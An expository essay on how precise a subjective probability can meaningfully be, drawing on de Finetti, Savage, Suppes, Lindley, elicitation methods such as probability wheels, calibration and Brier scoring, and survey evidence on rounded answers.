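# How precise a subjective probability can usefully be

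## Stating a degree of belief as a number

A subjective probability, or degree of belief, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Engineers, doctors, weather forecasters and military analysts use such numbers, often for events with no long record of similar cases. The arithmetic doesn't limit how many decimal places a person may give. Someone could put the probability that a new railway line will open on schedule at 0.601, but what would be different if she had said 0.599?

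How precise a subjective probability can usefully be depends on what the number stands for. The two standard ways to define it are by the price of a bet and by comparison with a chance that everyone agrees on.

### Fair prices and urns

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and one of the founders of the subjective theory, tied belief to betting. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a ticket pays £1,000 if the railway opens on schedule. Its fair price is £601 at a degree of belief of 0.601 and £599 at 0.599.

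The size of the prize affects the measurement. If the ticket pays only £1 and the smallest coin is a penny, prices of 59.9p and 60.1p both become 60p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prize that divides into only 100 parts can measure a probability to only two decimal places. With a bigger prize, wealth affects the answer, because a thousand pounds means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and their prices will reflect this as well as their beliefs about railways. Theorists avoid both problems by making the prize a quantity of utility, meaning value to the person concerned, which they can divide as finely as they like. This fixes the definition, but an interviewer cannot pay anyone in utility. The definition also assumes that each person has exactly one fair price, which is not true of someone who would buy the ticket for up to £580 but would not sell it for less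 than £620.

Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, starts by comparing uncertain events with draws from an urn, a standard that involves no prices. The urn holds N balls, R of them red, and someone draws one at random. The draw is random for a person if she would be equally happy to have a prize depend on any of the balls. If she finds an event just as uncertain as the drawing of a red ball, her probability for the event is R/N. With 1,000 balls in the urn, a probability of 0.601 means that the railway's opening on schedule matches an urn with 601 red balls, and 0.599 means that it matches one with 599. It cannot match both, because a red ball is more likely from the first urn. The number of balls sets the size of the steps between probabilities, so an urn of ten balls gives only tenths.

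The urn comparison requires people to separate how likely an event is from how they feel about it. Lindley gives the example of a £10,000 prize for a nuclear explosion within 50 miles, which would be worth much less to someone fleeing the radiation.

### How an interviewer finds the number

Decision analysts turned these definitions into elicitation, a procedure for obtaining a person's probabilities by questioning them. One well-known version comes from the Stanford Research Institute. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the institute's practice, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) sets it out step by step.

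The main tool is a probability wheel, a spinning disk with a fixed pointer and two sectors, orange and blue, whose sizes the interviewer can change. The interviewer asks which is more likely, the event in question or the pointer landing on orange. The interviewer first makes the orange sector so small that the respondent easily picks the event, then so large that the respondent easily picks orange. The interviewer then closes in from both sides until the respondent considers the two equally likely. The orange share of the disk at that point is the respondent's probability for the event.

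The manual includes a sample session, closely modelled on a real one, with a marketing man who must say whether yearly sales of a new machine will exceed 1,000 units. With the wheel at 20% orange, he bets on the machine, and at 80% he bets on the wheel. At 35% he finds the choice "a lot tougher" but stays with the machine. At 45% he says he would flip a coin, and the interviewer moves on to another sales figure. The resulting number is not very exact, because the interviewer never tried 40% or 50%.

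More questions would help only as long as the respondent can answer them clearly. Each clear answer can halve the remaining range, so ten would narrow it from between 0 and 1 to slightly less than 0.001. But to separate 0.601 from 0.599, an interviewer has to ask whether she would rather bet on the railway or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 600 red balls in 1,000, and it is hard to imagine anyone answering that with conviction. A shrug would show only that she can't tell which is more likely, not that she considers them exactly equal. If she also shrugs at 580 red balls and at 620, she can't mean that the railway is exactly as likely as each of those draws, because the two draws have different probabilities.

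The instruments used to elicit probabilities also limit precision. On a wheel, the gap between 0.599 and 0.601 is less than three quarters of a degree. Staël von Holstein and Matheson also mention an imaginary urn of 1,000 balls, which would allow finer steps, but they prefer the wheel because people find it easier to picture. People have trouble judging a proportion exactly even when they can see it. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes a 1961 experiment in which a psychologist showed an audience grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each. In this and similar experiments, the average estimate of a proportion was mostly within 5% of the truth. That is impressive, but a single square is 0.0025 of the grid, which is more than the gap between 0.599 and 0.601.

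An interviewer can use money instead of a wheel. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, describes a choice between a sure sum and a lottery that pays $10,000 if the event happens and $1 if it does not. The interviewer varies the sure sum until the expert doesn't mind which he gets, then calculates the probability at which the lottery's expected value equals that sum. For a probability of 0.601 the sum is about $6,010, and for 0.599 about $5,990. But the sum also depends on the expert's attitude to risk. A cautious expert who believes the probability is 0.6 might settle for $5,500, and the interviewer would then calculate 0.55. That $500 error is much larger than the $20 difference between 0.601 and 0.599.

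When the subject is a quantity, such as next year's sales, the interviewer can also fix the probability and vary the quantity. Dstl suggests asking an expert for the most likely value, treating it as the halfway point, and then asking the expert to split the range on each side at the point where he would be equally happy to bet £10 on either part. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise stopping at quarters, because each answer depends on the ones before it and the errors build up. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment in which fixing the quantity and finding the probability worked slightly better than the reverse, and most participants preferred it.

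Renooij reports that many experts dislike writing down probabilities as numbers, because a number suggests an accuracy they feel they cannot provide. They would rather put a mark on a scale.

### Checking a number against events

Whether or not the railway opens, that one outcome reveals little about how good the stated probability was, since 0.601 and 0.599 both allow for either outcome. Over many events, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 0.6 probability of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 120 of them. If it rains on only 100, the frequency was 0.5, and her probability was too high. Calibration errors can be large. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) cites studies in which people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true value of some quantity, but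 as few as 65% of the ranges may have contained it.

A difference in the third decimal is much harder to detect. Among 1,000 independent events, the expected number of occurrences is 601 at a probability of 0.601 and 599 at 0.599, but chance typically moves the count by about 15 either way.

Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A scoring rule, which attaches a penalty to each forecast, measures more than calibration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 0.3 averages 0.21, while one who knew whether it would rain and said 1 or 0 accordingly would score 0.

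Lindley credits this squared penalty to de Finetti and notes that forecasters have trained with it. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5 or 0.7. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, so she would do best to pretend to be certain. Under the Brier score, misreporting by 0.002 raises the expected penalty, but only by a tiny amount.

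A probability can also be stated as odds or log-odds. The odds in favour of an event with probability p are p divided by 1 minus p, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Renooij suggests that odds or log-odds may suit experts better when the event is rare, because these scales avoid very small numbers.

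| Scale | 0.601 | 0.599 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red balls in an urn of 1,000 | 601 | 599 | 2 |
| Fair price of a £1,000 ticket | £601 | £599 | £2 |
| Odds in favour | 1.506 to 1 | 1.494 to 1 | about 0.013 |
| Log-odds | 0.410 | 0.401 | about 0.008 |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.1592 | 0.1608 | 0.0016 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.3612 | 0.3588 | 0.0024 |

The two numbers are close together on all of these scales, partly because they lie near the middle of the range. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 are also 0.002 apart, but their odds differ by a factor of three and their log-odds by about 1.1, which is about 130 times the log-odds difference in the railway case.

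### Three meanings of "meaningful"

Someone who says that the difference between 0.601 and 0.599 is meaningful may mean that the belief really has one of those values and not the other, that a person can find and report the value, or that the difference affects the accuracy of a forecast or a decision. People who argue about decimal places often shift between these claims. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) separates the first two of these claims. He asks what would make two different numbers stand for two different states of belief, and sets aside how to measure beliefs in practice through bets and surveys.

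A person can consistently hold that a degree of belief has an exact value and that nobody can find it. Lindley defends this view by arguing that someone who has no idea how to measure the distance to the moon may still believe that there is such a distance. He assumes only that people would wish to measure their uncertainty if they knew how. The comparison is persuasive if a belief, like a distance, has a definite size before anyone measures it. It is less persuasive if a degree of belief is only the price at which a person would trade a bet, because someone without a single price then has no exact value to find. Certain axioms about rational preference yield exact probabilities for anyone who satisfies them, but real people may not satisfy them. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, explored ways of measuring belief inexactly instead.

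A person can also report an exact number without holding an exact belief. If she asks three colleagues about the railway, hears 0.58, 0.60 and 0.623, and takes the average, she will say 0.601 today and repeat it tomorrow, but the last digit came from dividing by three. The questioning can also shape the answer. O'Hagan asked people on his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Since the order of two questions can change the answers, a steady third decimal is weak evidence that the person held so exact a belief before the interviewer asked.

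How precisely someone can state a probability is a separate question from how much precision her decision requires. Someone who counts 601 red balls in an urn of 1,000 can hold and report a degree of belief in red of exactly 0.601. But if her only choice is whether to take an even-money bet on red, she should accept at both 0.601 and 0.599. The same difference would matter to a company that could buy a million tickets, each costing 60p and paying £1 if a separate event occurs. If the probability of each event is 0.601, the company can expect to gain £1,000, and if it is 0.599, to lose £1,000. Whether the company should buy therefore depends on which number is right, even if nobody there can tell.

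## Whether beliefs have exact values that could be measured

The best-known argument that a rational person's beliefs have exact values comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he starts from choices between acts, each of which leads to some consequence in every state the world might be in. Buying the railway ticket, for example, leads to £1,000 if the line opens on schedule and to nothing if it opens late. Savage lays down seven postulates about how a rational person ranks acts. He proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she had one exact probability for every event and always picked the act with the highest expected value.

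### From choices to numbers

Savage defines "more probable" by what a person would bet on. If she would rather have a prize depend on the railway's opening on schedule than on rain tomorrow, then she considers the opening on schedule more probable. To keep this ranking orderly, his postulates require that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences never run in a circle. Her choice of which event to bet on must not change with the prize. It must also stay the same if both bets are changed to win on a third event as well, provided that event can't occur together with either of the original two.

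These conditions rank events by probability but do not yet give them numbers. Suppose she considers only whether the railway opens on schedule or late, and she thinks opening on schedule is more probable. Any probability above 0.5 for opening on schedule fits that judgment, including 0.599, 0.601 and 0.99.

The exact number comes from one further postulate, the partition axiom. Whenever a person considers an event B less probable than an event C, she must be able to divide all the possibilities into pieces so small that adding any one of them to B still leaves it less probable than C. Savage defends this by imagining a coin. Suppose B is drawing a red ball from an urn with 599 red balls in 1,000, and C is drawing one from an urn with 601 in 1,000. Nine tosses of a fair coin have 512 possible sequences of heads and tails, each with a probability of just under 0.002. A bet that wins on either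 B or one particular sequence is therefore still worse than a bet on C. Fourteen tosses would be enough if the probabilities of B and C differed by only 0.0001. The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair, as long as no single sequence is too probable.

Because the axiom covers every pair of events, however close, the pieces must get smaller without limit. Savage proves that the person can then divide the possibilities into any number of equally probable parts, which she can use to measure her probability that the railway will open on schedule. With ten parts, she counts how many she can combine without the combination becoming more probable than the railway's opening on schedule. If she can combine six but not seven, her probability is at least 0.6 and less than 0.7. With 100 parts she might be able to combine 60, and with 1,000 parts, 601. Each tenfold division adds a decimal place, and her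 exact probability is the limit of these fractions.

### What Savage thought of vague probabilities

Savage's postulates imply that he could determine, as accurately as he liked, his probability that the next president would be a Democrat, but he admitted that he could do so "only roughly". At a London seminar in 1959, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), he compared the odds a person would offer on an event with the price at which she would sell her car, and said that both are "afflicted with vagueness". He said that anyone can in principle work out their own probabilities for the velocity of neon light in beer by asking how they would bet, but that "no one is really prepared to do so with much precision".

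Savage also saw that indifference is hard to tell from indecision. If a person is exactly indifferent between two bets, a small bonus on either should make her prefer it. Suppose she has no preference between the railway ticket and a ticket that pays £1,000 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 600 of the 1,000 balls are red. If she still has no preference when someone adds £5 to the railway ticket, she was undecided, not indifferent. Savage thought the test imperfect, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus, and he suspected that this difficulty was closely connected to the vagueness of probabilities. One remedy would be to accept that people cannot compare some acts, but Savage guessed that this would prove "a blind alley losing much in power and advancing little".

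Savage also objected to assigning probabilities to probabilities. He reports Max Woodbury's objection that a person who does this can average the possible values and arrive at a single exact probability after all. If she says her probability for the railway is equally likely to be 0.58 or 0.622, for example, the average is 0.601. The second layer of probabilities would presumably be vague too and would need a third, and so on without end.

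In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia (2021) follows the question through Savage's later papers and letters. In 1962 Savage called vagueness "a truth, sometimes unpleasant but not to be escaped by a new theory". The next year he told the economist William Fellner, a critic of his postulates, that he made more realistic assumptions in practice but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on them.

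In the title of *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes between a belief whose exact value a person can't find and a belief that has none. He calls the view that a rational person must have a single probability function "strict Bayesian". Savage's remark that he could not determine "that number" for his belief about the next president suggests that he thought there was one. His definitions make this hard to maintain, because he insisted that decisions, not introspection, must settle what a person prefers.

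### Suppes's objection

Savage treated vagueness as a failure to live up to the theory, but Patrick Suppes thought the theory required something that rationality does not. He presented *The Measurement of Belief* in February 1974 at a joint meeting of the Royal Statistical Society and the British Psychological Society, and began with the unease that almost everyone feels about "always asking for the next decimal".

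His argument starts from a difference between Savage's postulates. Most of them restrict whatever preferences a person happens to have. The rule against circles, for example, applies to any set of options. Suppes calls these rationality axioms. The partition axiom is a structure axiom, which means that it asserts that something exists, in this case a division of the world into ever smaller pieces. (Savage's assumption that at least one consequence is better than another is a structure axiom too, but a harmless one.)

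Suppes argues that a requirement of pure rationality should still hold when some possibilities are removed. If a voter ranks three candidates and one of them dies, her ranking of the other two should stand. Removing options cannot create a circle in preferences that had none, so the rule against circular preferences still holds. The partition axiom can fail, because without the coin only "on schedule" and "late" remain, leaving none of the small pieces the axiom requires.

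Suppes also proposes a stricter test, that a rationality axiom must follow from the existence of the probabilities the theory sets out to establish. Suppose someone assigns a probability of exactly 0.6 to "on schedule" and 0.4 to "late", and considers no other events. Her beliefs are exact, yet they violate the partition axiom, because the only event she can add to "late" is "on schedule", which produces a certainty. The axiom therefore doesn't follow from having exact beliefs, and it fails this test.

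A person can be rational while considering only a few events, and she doesn't have to add coin tosses to them. Suppes describes a patient who must decide whether to have major surgery, with some risk of death, or live with the disease. He finds it "psychologically very unrealistic" to suppose that thinking about sequences of coin tosses would help. He thinks most decisions involve few options and few relevant events. For example, a bread distributor must order one of three quantities without knowing whether it will rain.

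Without the partition axiom, Savage's rationality axioms cannot supply exact probabilities. A person's comparisons can even satisfy all of them and still match no set of probabilities. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, the logician Dana Scott found a further condition that guarantees a match. It concerns two lists of events in which every basic outcome appears as often on one list as on the other. The probabilities on the two lists must then add up to the same total, so nobody may judge each event on one list at least as probable as its partner on the other, and one of them strictly more probable. The lists can be of any length, so this is really an endless series of conditions. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, prove that no finite set of axioms can guarantee a match in a language that contains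 only comparisons of probability.

Checking such conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten basic outcomes give 1,024 events and more than half a million pairs to compare. Even if a person passed every check, a range of probabilities would often fit her comparisons, as in the railway case, where any probability above 0.5 fits.

The rationality axioms do not require a person to settle the next decimal place. Someone whose comparisons satisfy every axiom, but who declines to choose between 0.601 and 0.599, has made no mistake. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people lack exact beliefs. Most people can imagine tossing a coin nine times, which gives 512 equally likely sequences and so a scale with steps of about 0.002. But they still have to compare the railway prediction with points on that scale, and Savage's postulate that a person can compare any two acts assumes that they can. Suppes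 thought the ordering axioms reasonable, although someone who can't say whether the prediction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball, whether there are 580, 600 or 620 of them, does not seem to satisfy those axioms.

### A ruler with a fixed number of marks

Suppes wanted to keep measurement. Instead of unlimited coin tosses, he assumes a finite set of standard events whose probabilities everyone can agree on, such as the outcomes of a fixed number of tosses or draws from an urn with a fixed number of balls. The person whose beliefs are being measured compares every other event with these.

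Four of his axioms come from de Finetti and apply to all events. The person can rank any two events by probability, and her ranking is transitive. Combining each of two events with a third that overlaps neither does not change which of the two is more probable. No event is less probable than an impossible one, and a certain event is more probable than an impossible one.

The other three axioms concern only the standard events. There are finitely many, and each one that can happen is more probable than an impossible event. Finally, if one standard event is at least as probable as another, combining the second with some standard event makes the two equally probable. The smallest standard events must therefore have equal probabilities. If there are n of them, each has probability 1/n, and any combination of m of them has probability m/n.

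The theorem that an event's upper and lower probabilities never differ by more than 1/n follows almost at once. The probabilities 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 are like the marks on a ruler. Since the person can rank every event against every standard event, each event either matches a mark or falls between two neighbouring marks. If it matches, its probability is exact. If it falls between two marks, the lower mark is its lower probability and the upper mark is its upper probability, so they differ by 1/n. Suppes holds that "further questions about precision are mistaken", including requests for another decimal place.

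Suppose that n is 10, as in an urn of ten balls, and that a person thinks the railway is more likely to open on schedule than one of six named balls is to be drawn, but less likely than one of seven. Their lower probability for "on schedule" is then 0.6 and their upper probability is 0.7. For "late", the bounds are 0.3 and 0.4. The upper probability of one outcome and the lower probability of the other add up to 1, but the two lower probabilities add up to 0.9. Cedric Smith and I. J. Good had already worked with lower and upper probabilities, but Suppes derived them from simple comparisons.

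With ten balls, 0.599 falls in the band from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.601 in the band from 0.6 to 0.7. The urn separates these two numbers only because the boundary at 0.6 lies between them. It is less precise than this suggests, since 0.601 and 0.699 fall in the same band. To place any probability within a band 0.002 wide, the urn must contain at least 500 balls.

| Standard events | n | Width of a band | Band containing 0.599 | Band containing 0.601 |
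|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn of 10 balls | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 4 coin tosses | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 8 coin tosses | 256 | about 0.004 | 0.598 to 0.602 | 0.598 to 0.602 |
| Urn of 500 balls | 500 | 0.002 | 0.598 to 0.600 | 0.600 to 0.602 |

Eight coin tosses give a much finer scale than ten balls, yet they leave 0.599 and 0.601 together.

The theory limits how many questions an interviewer may ask, but it doesn't make the questions easier. To place the railway in a band with ten balls, the person must say whether its opening on schedule is more probable than drawing one of six balls from the ten. If her degree of belief is near 0.6, this is as hard as comparing it with drawing one of 600 red balls from 1,000. Suppes removes the exact numbers, but his ordering axiom still requires every exact comparison, even between two events in the same band.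 If her degrees of belief for two railway lines are 0.601 and 0.599, eight coin tosses give both the same bounds, but she must still say which is more probable. Ibeling and colleagues note that comparisons appear more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates. That is some reason to trust comparisons more, but not to expect an answer when the gap is 0.002.

Suppes also acknowledged that his standard events are a structural assumption of the kind he had criticized in Savage, though a milder one, and he doubted that they would satisfy the patient facing surgery. He described a much cruder system as well, which sorts events into only five classes: certain, more likely than not, as likely as not, less likely than not, and impossible. Under that system, events with probabilities of 0.601 and 0.599 are both "more likely than not". He thought that in many cases this is about as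 much as people know of their own beliefs.

### Differences too small to notice

Someone who has no preference between the railway and 580 red balls, or between the railway and 620, cannot be judging the railway equal to both. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce had faced the same problem with preferences, and *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce 1956) drops the assumption that indifference carries over from one pair to the next. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups that run from one lump to five, each with a hundredth of a lump more than the one before. She can't tell neighbouring cups apart and is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

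A semiorder is a ranking that allows for this. Suppes applies the idea to probability with three conditions on the relation "noticeably more probable":

- No event is noticeably more probable than itself.
- If A is noticeably more probable than B, and C than D, then A is noticeably more probable than D, or C than B.
- If A is noticeably more probable than B, and B than C, then any further event is either noticeably less probable than A or noticeably more probable than C.

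These conditions are easiest to understand with a fixed threshold. Suppose a person notices a difference only when it exceeds 0.03. In the last condition, A and C are more than 0.06 apart, so no event can be within 0.03 of both. If her degree of belief in the railway is 0.6, she can consistently fail to distinguish it from 580 red balls or from 620, while noticing that 620 is more than 580.

She won't directly notice the difference between 0.601 and 0.599 either, but if her threshold were fixed at 0.03, an interviewer could detect it by having her compare the railway with an urn of 630 red balls in 1,000. She would notice the gap if her degree of belief about the railway were 0.599, which is 0.031 below the urn, but not if it were 0.601, which is only 0.029 below. By varying the proportion of red balls until she just begins to notice a gap, the interviewer could work out her degree of belief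 to as many decimals as the urn allows. A semiorder therefore doesn't by itself rule out exact values. The difference is undetectable only if her threshold is inexact too, so that she notices a gap of 0.031 on one day and misses it on another.

In Suppes's theorem, the semiorder comes from the standard events. One event is noticeably more probable than another when some standard event lies strictly between them. With ten balls, 0.601 is noticeably greater than 0.599 because 0.6 lies between them, but 0.699 is not noticeably greater than 0.601. The semiorder therefore reflects the spacing of the standard events more than anyone's ability to tell probabilities apart.

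### Newton, thermometers and orders of magnitude

Several people at the 1974 meeting defended Savage. Lindley, who had long supported the theory, said that its demand for a probability for everything is absurd if taken literally. But he argued that nobody rejects Newton's mechanics because physicists can't predict the whole future of the universe from the present positions and velocities of its particles. People work with approximations, and with small parts of the world. To satisfy the partition axiom, Lindley could imagine a point chosen at random in a square, which he said provides all the small pieces that Savage needs and is no harder than making any other standard of measurement. He had also found the idea useful in managerial problems in medicine, where Suppes had thought such devices unrealistic.

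Smith, a statistician at the Galton Laboratory in London, compared probability with temperature. Physicists define the absolute temperature scale using ideal, reversible heat engines, but theoretical arguments about these engines justify measuring temperature with an ordinary thermometer. Similarly, Savage's coin tosses might define the scale of probability even if nobody uses them to measure it. Smith was less sure that real people's attitudes fit on a numerical scale at all. He believed scientists still defined hardness only as an order, in which diamond scratches glass and glass scratches wood, and he considered probability, as an attitude of mind, even less measurable than hardness.

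James Dickey, a statistician at University College London, said that no one needs an infinite number of decimals to make a decision, and that "much wisdom follows from mere orders of magnitude". He also defended imaginary coins as a way to think more clearly. Fear, wishful thinking and accidental features of the choice at hand influence a patient's beliefs. Imagining other choices, with other bets and options, could help him free his beliefs from these influences.

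Suppes answered Smith that the analogy with physics supports inexact measurement. He said the proper comparison was with weighing an object against a set of standard weights, which everyone accepts is approximate and needs a theory of error. He found it incongruous to accept this for physical quantities but demand axioms that yield exact measurements of belief. He told Dickey that he did not object to structural axioms as tools, but wanted people to recognize which axioms were structural.

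Lindley has a good case on the partition axiom. A random point in a square is easy to imagine, and Suppes's own theory depends on a cruder version of the same device. The comparison with Newton is weaker if it is meant to justify the extra decimals. Savage had already warned that his theory "cannot safely be compared with ordinary scientific theories in this respect". Ordinary scientific theories predict events in the world, while Savage's is a code of consistency for the person who uses it. An astronomer can measure how far a planet is from its predicted position, but nobody can observe a true degree of belief and check how far 0.601 is from it.

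### Beliefs formed when someone asks

Suppes had a more radical doubt, about the belief itself rather than the method of measuring it. He thought it a mistake to picture beliefs as stored in memory in a fixed form. When someone asks a question, the person constructs a belief to answer it, and a different question can lead to a different construction. He took the idea from work on memory, especially by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who held that people largely reconstruct what they remember. Suppes compared beliefs to the leaves on a tree, which "tremble and move under even a minor current of information". He also compared measuring belief to measurement in quantum mechanics, but only in the general sense that measuring a very small object disturbs it and better instruments cannot remove the disturbance.

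If he is right, the thermometer analogy has a problem. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, but a physicist can calculate by how much, or use a smaller thermometer. The correction makes sense because the tea had a temperature before anyone measured it, and because different thermometers agree. An interviewer has no such assurance about a belief that had no number until she asked for one. An urn with more balls or a wheel with finer divisions would not help.

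Some evidence supported this view. Suppes said that experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who spoke at the same meeting, showed how much the results depend on the method of measurement. Another participant, A. D. Lovie, mentioned unpublished work in which people's probability estimates changed with the units they had to use. Similarly, the probabilities given by O'Hagan's course participants depended on which of two census questions came first. But Suppes admitted that he had no good ideas about how the construction works. His one definite suggestion was to borrow mathematical models of learning, such as one that fitted data on kindergarten children learning to tell triangles from quadrilaterals and pentagons. Such models can describe how responses change with practice, but they are far from explaining why someone gives a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.65.

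Constructing a belief does not in itself make it inexact. Suppes acknowledged that constructions in geometry give exact results, but he claimed that slight changes in the situation easily disturb the construction of beliefs. How much this matters depends on the size of the disturbance, and he gave no figure for it. If rewording a question moved people's answers by 0.05, it would make little sense to say that a belief was 0.601 rather than 0.599, though the distinction would still hold if rewording moved them by only 0.0001.

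Lindley and Dickey both offered advice that someone who accepts Suppes's view could still follow. Lindley recommended assessing several related probabilities and revising them until they are consistent. A person who gives the railway 0.6 for opening on schedule and 0.45 for opening late has to change something, since the two must add up to 1. She could settle on 0.6 and 0.4, 0.55 and 0.45, or something in between. As Savage conceded, the theory doesn't determine which, so the final number is partly her decision. Dickey recommended assessing the same probability in several ways and from many starting points. If her answers kept falling between 0.58 and 0.62, that would be good evidence that she has a stable belief of about 0.6, but not that the belief is 0.601.

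## How finely people judge and report probabilities

Dickey recommended assessing a probability several times. Doing so can reveal small differences only if people report them, and most people answer in steps much larger than 0.002.

### Round numbers

Much of the evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people conducted every two years since 1992. Interviewers ask for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, losing a job within a year or leaving an inheritance of at least $10,000. Respondents can give any whole number from 0 to 100. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed seven rounds of the survey, each with 22 to 38 of these questions. Answers other than multiples of 5 were rare and usually close to 0 or 100.

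A single round answer is hard to interpret, because someone who says 60% may believe exactly that or may have rounded 57% or 64%. Manski and Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), proposed using a person's other answers to infer how much they round. Someone who also gives answers of 37% and 82% evidently uses single percentage points, so their 60% probably stands for something between 59.5% and 60.5%. If all their answers are multiples of 10, their 60% could stand for anything from 55% to 65%. The researcher then works with the range instead of the single number. Even the narrower range is five times as wide as the gap between 0.599 and 0.601, and the survey would record both of those probabilities as 60%.

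Giustinelli and colleagues inferred each person's rounding separately for the middle of the scale, from 25 to 75, and for the two ends. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Giving finer answers near the ends makes sense if people think in terms of odds, which change more with each percentage point there. Respondents also used 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Those with more education and greater cognitive ability rounded less.

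According to Manski and Molinari, people may round probabilities for at least two reasons. Some may want to keep the conversation simple, so their beliefs could be more precise than their answers. Others may have only a rough idea and no more precise number to report. Someone in either group could say 60%, so the answer alone doesn't show why they rounded. Each person's rounding changed little between survey waves, which suggests a lasting habit.

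Many people will use finer numbers for something familiar. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) analysed an experiment in which 83 people estimated how often various kinds of weather occur in Ireland, again in whole numbers from 0 to 100. About 45% of the answers were not multiples of 5, although multiples of 5 were still overrepresented, making up 55% of the answers but only 21 of the 101 available numbers.

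Sometimes researchers choose the steps in which people report probabilities. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India in which people expressed a probability by moving up to ten beans from a cup to a plate. This limited answers to the nearest 10%, which the researchers accepted to make the task easier. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to examine whether coarse answers make forecasts less accurate.

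### When 50% means "I don't know"

As Giustinelli and colleagues recount, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin suggested in 1999 that some people say 50% to express that they don't know. For example, a person who says 50% about a railway she has never heard of may only be declining to answer, rather than reporting a probability as she would for a coin toss.

One sign of the second meaning is that a person's probabilities add up to more than 100%. If she has no idea whether the line will open early, on schedule or late, and says 50% to each, her answers total 150%. Such answers also distort averages. If 80 people out of 100 think an event has a 20% chance, and the other 20 say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 26%, which is 6 percentage points higher than the average among people who had an opinion.

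Other researchers have proposed that people have a range of possible probabilities in mind and report whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is nearest to the one they find most plausible. On this account, someone whose most plausible value is 60% or 70% says 50%. This can't describe everyone, because most respondents in an earlier survey rounded to the nearest multiple of 5. A person's other answers also help in interpreting a 50%. It probably means about 50% if the person elsewhere says 45% and 55%, but could mean anything from 25% to 75% if they only ever say 0%, 50% or 100%.

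### Asking again, and asking another way

The most direct way to check an answer is to ask the same person the same question again. The Health and Retirement Study repeats many of its questions after two years, but that is long enough for people's health, jobs and opinions to change. An experiment by Nilsson and colleagues (2009), described by Costello and Watts, avoided this problem by repeating the questions within the experiment. Participants judged whether various countries had more than 6,230,780 inhabitants and gave their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, judging every statement twice in separate blocks. But the scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so the smallest change participants could report was 50 times the gap between 0.599 and 0.601.

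The Irish weather estimates give another measure of how much a person's answers vary. Participants estimated the probabilities of a cloudy day, a cold day, a day that is both, and a day that is either. The first two probabilities must add up to the same total as the last two. For example, 0.7 for cloudy and 0.4 for cold fit with 0.3 for both and 0.8 for either, since each pair adds up to 1.1. Across 996 sets of four answers, the difference between the two totals averaged 0.0066, but its standard deviation was 0.27. If the four answers have independent errors of the same typical size, each is typically off by about 0.14. This may overstate the random error, because some people may have misunderstood "or".

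Health researchers have compared ways of asking people for probabilities. *Supplementary material 2*, published by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, describes experiments designed for students of medicine, nursing and midwifery in York. Each student played a practitioner who saw 6 to 13 patients a day, gave each patient one of two pills, and learned how many recovered. After 10 or 25 days, the student had to estimate what proportion of all patients would recover with the better pill and say how uncertain that estimate was. Because the computer had recorded every patient the student saw, the researchers could calculate what an ideal observer would have concluded and compare it with the student's answer. Students earned more money for more accurate answers.

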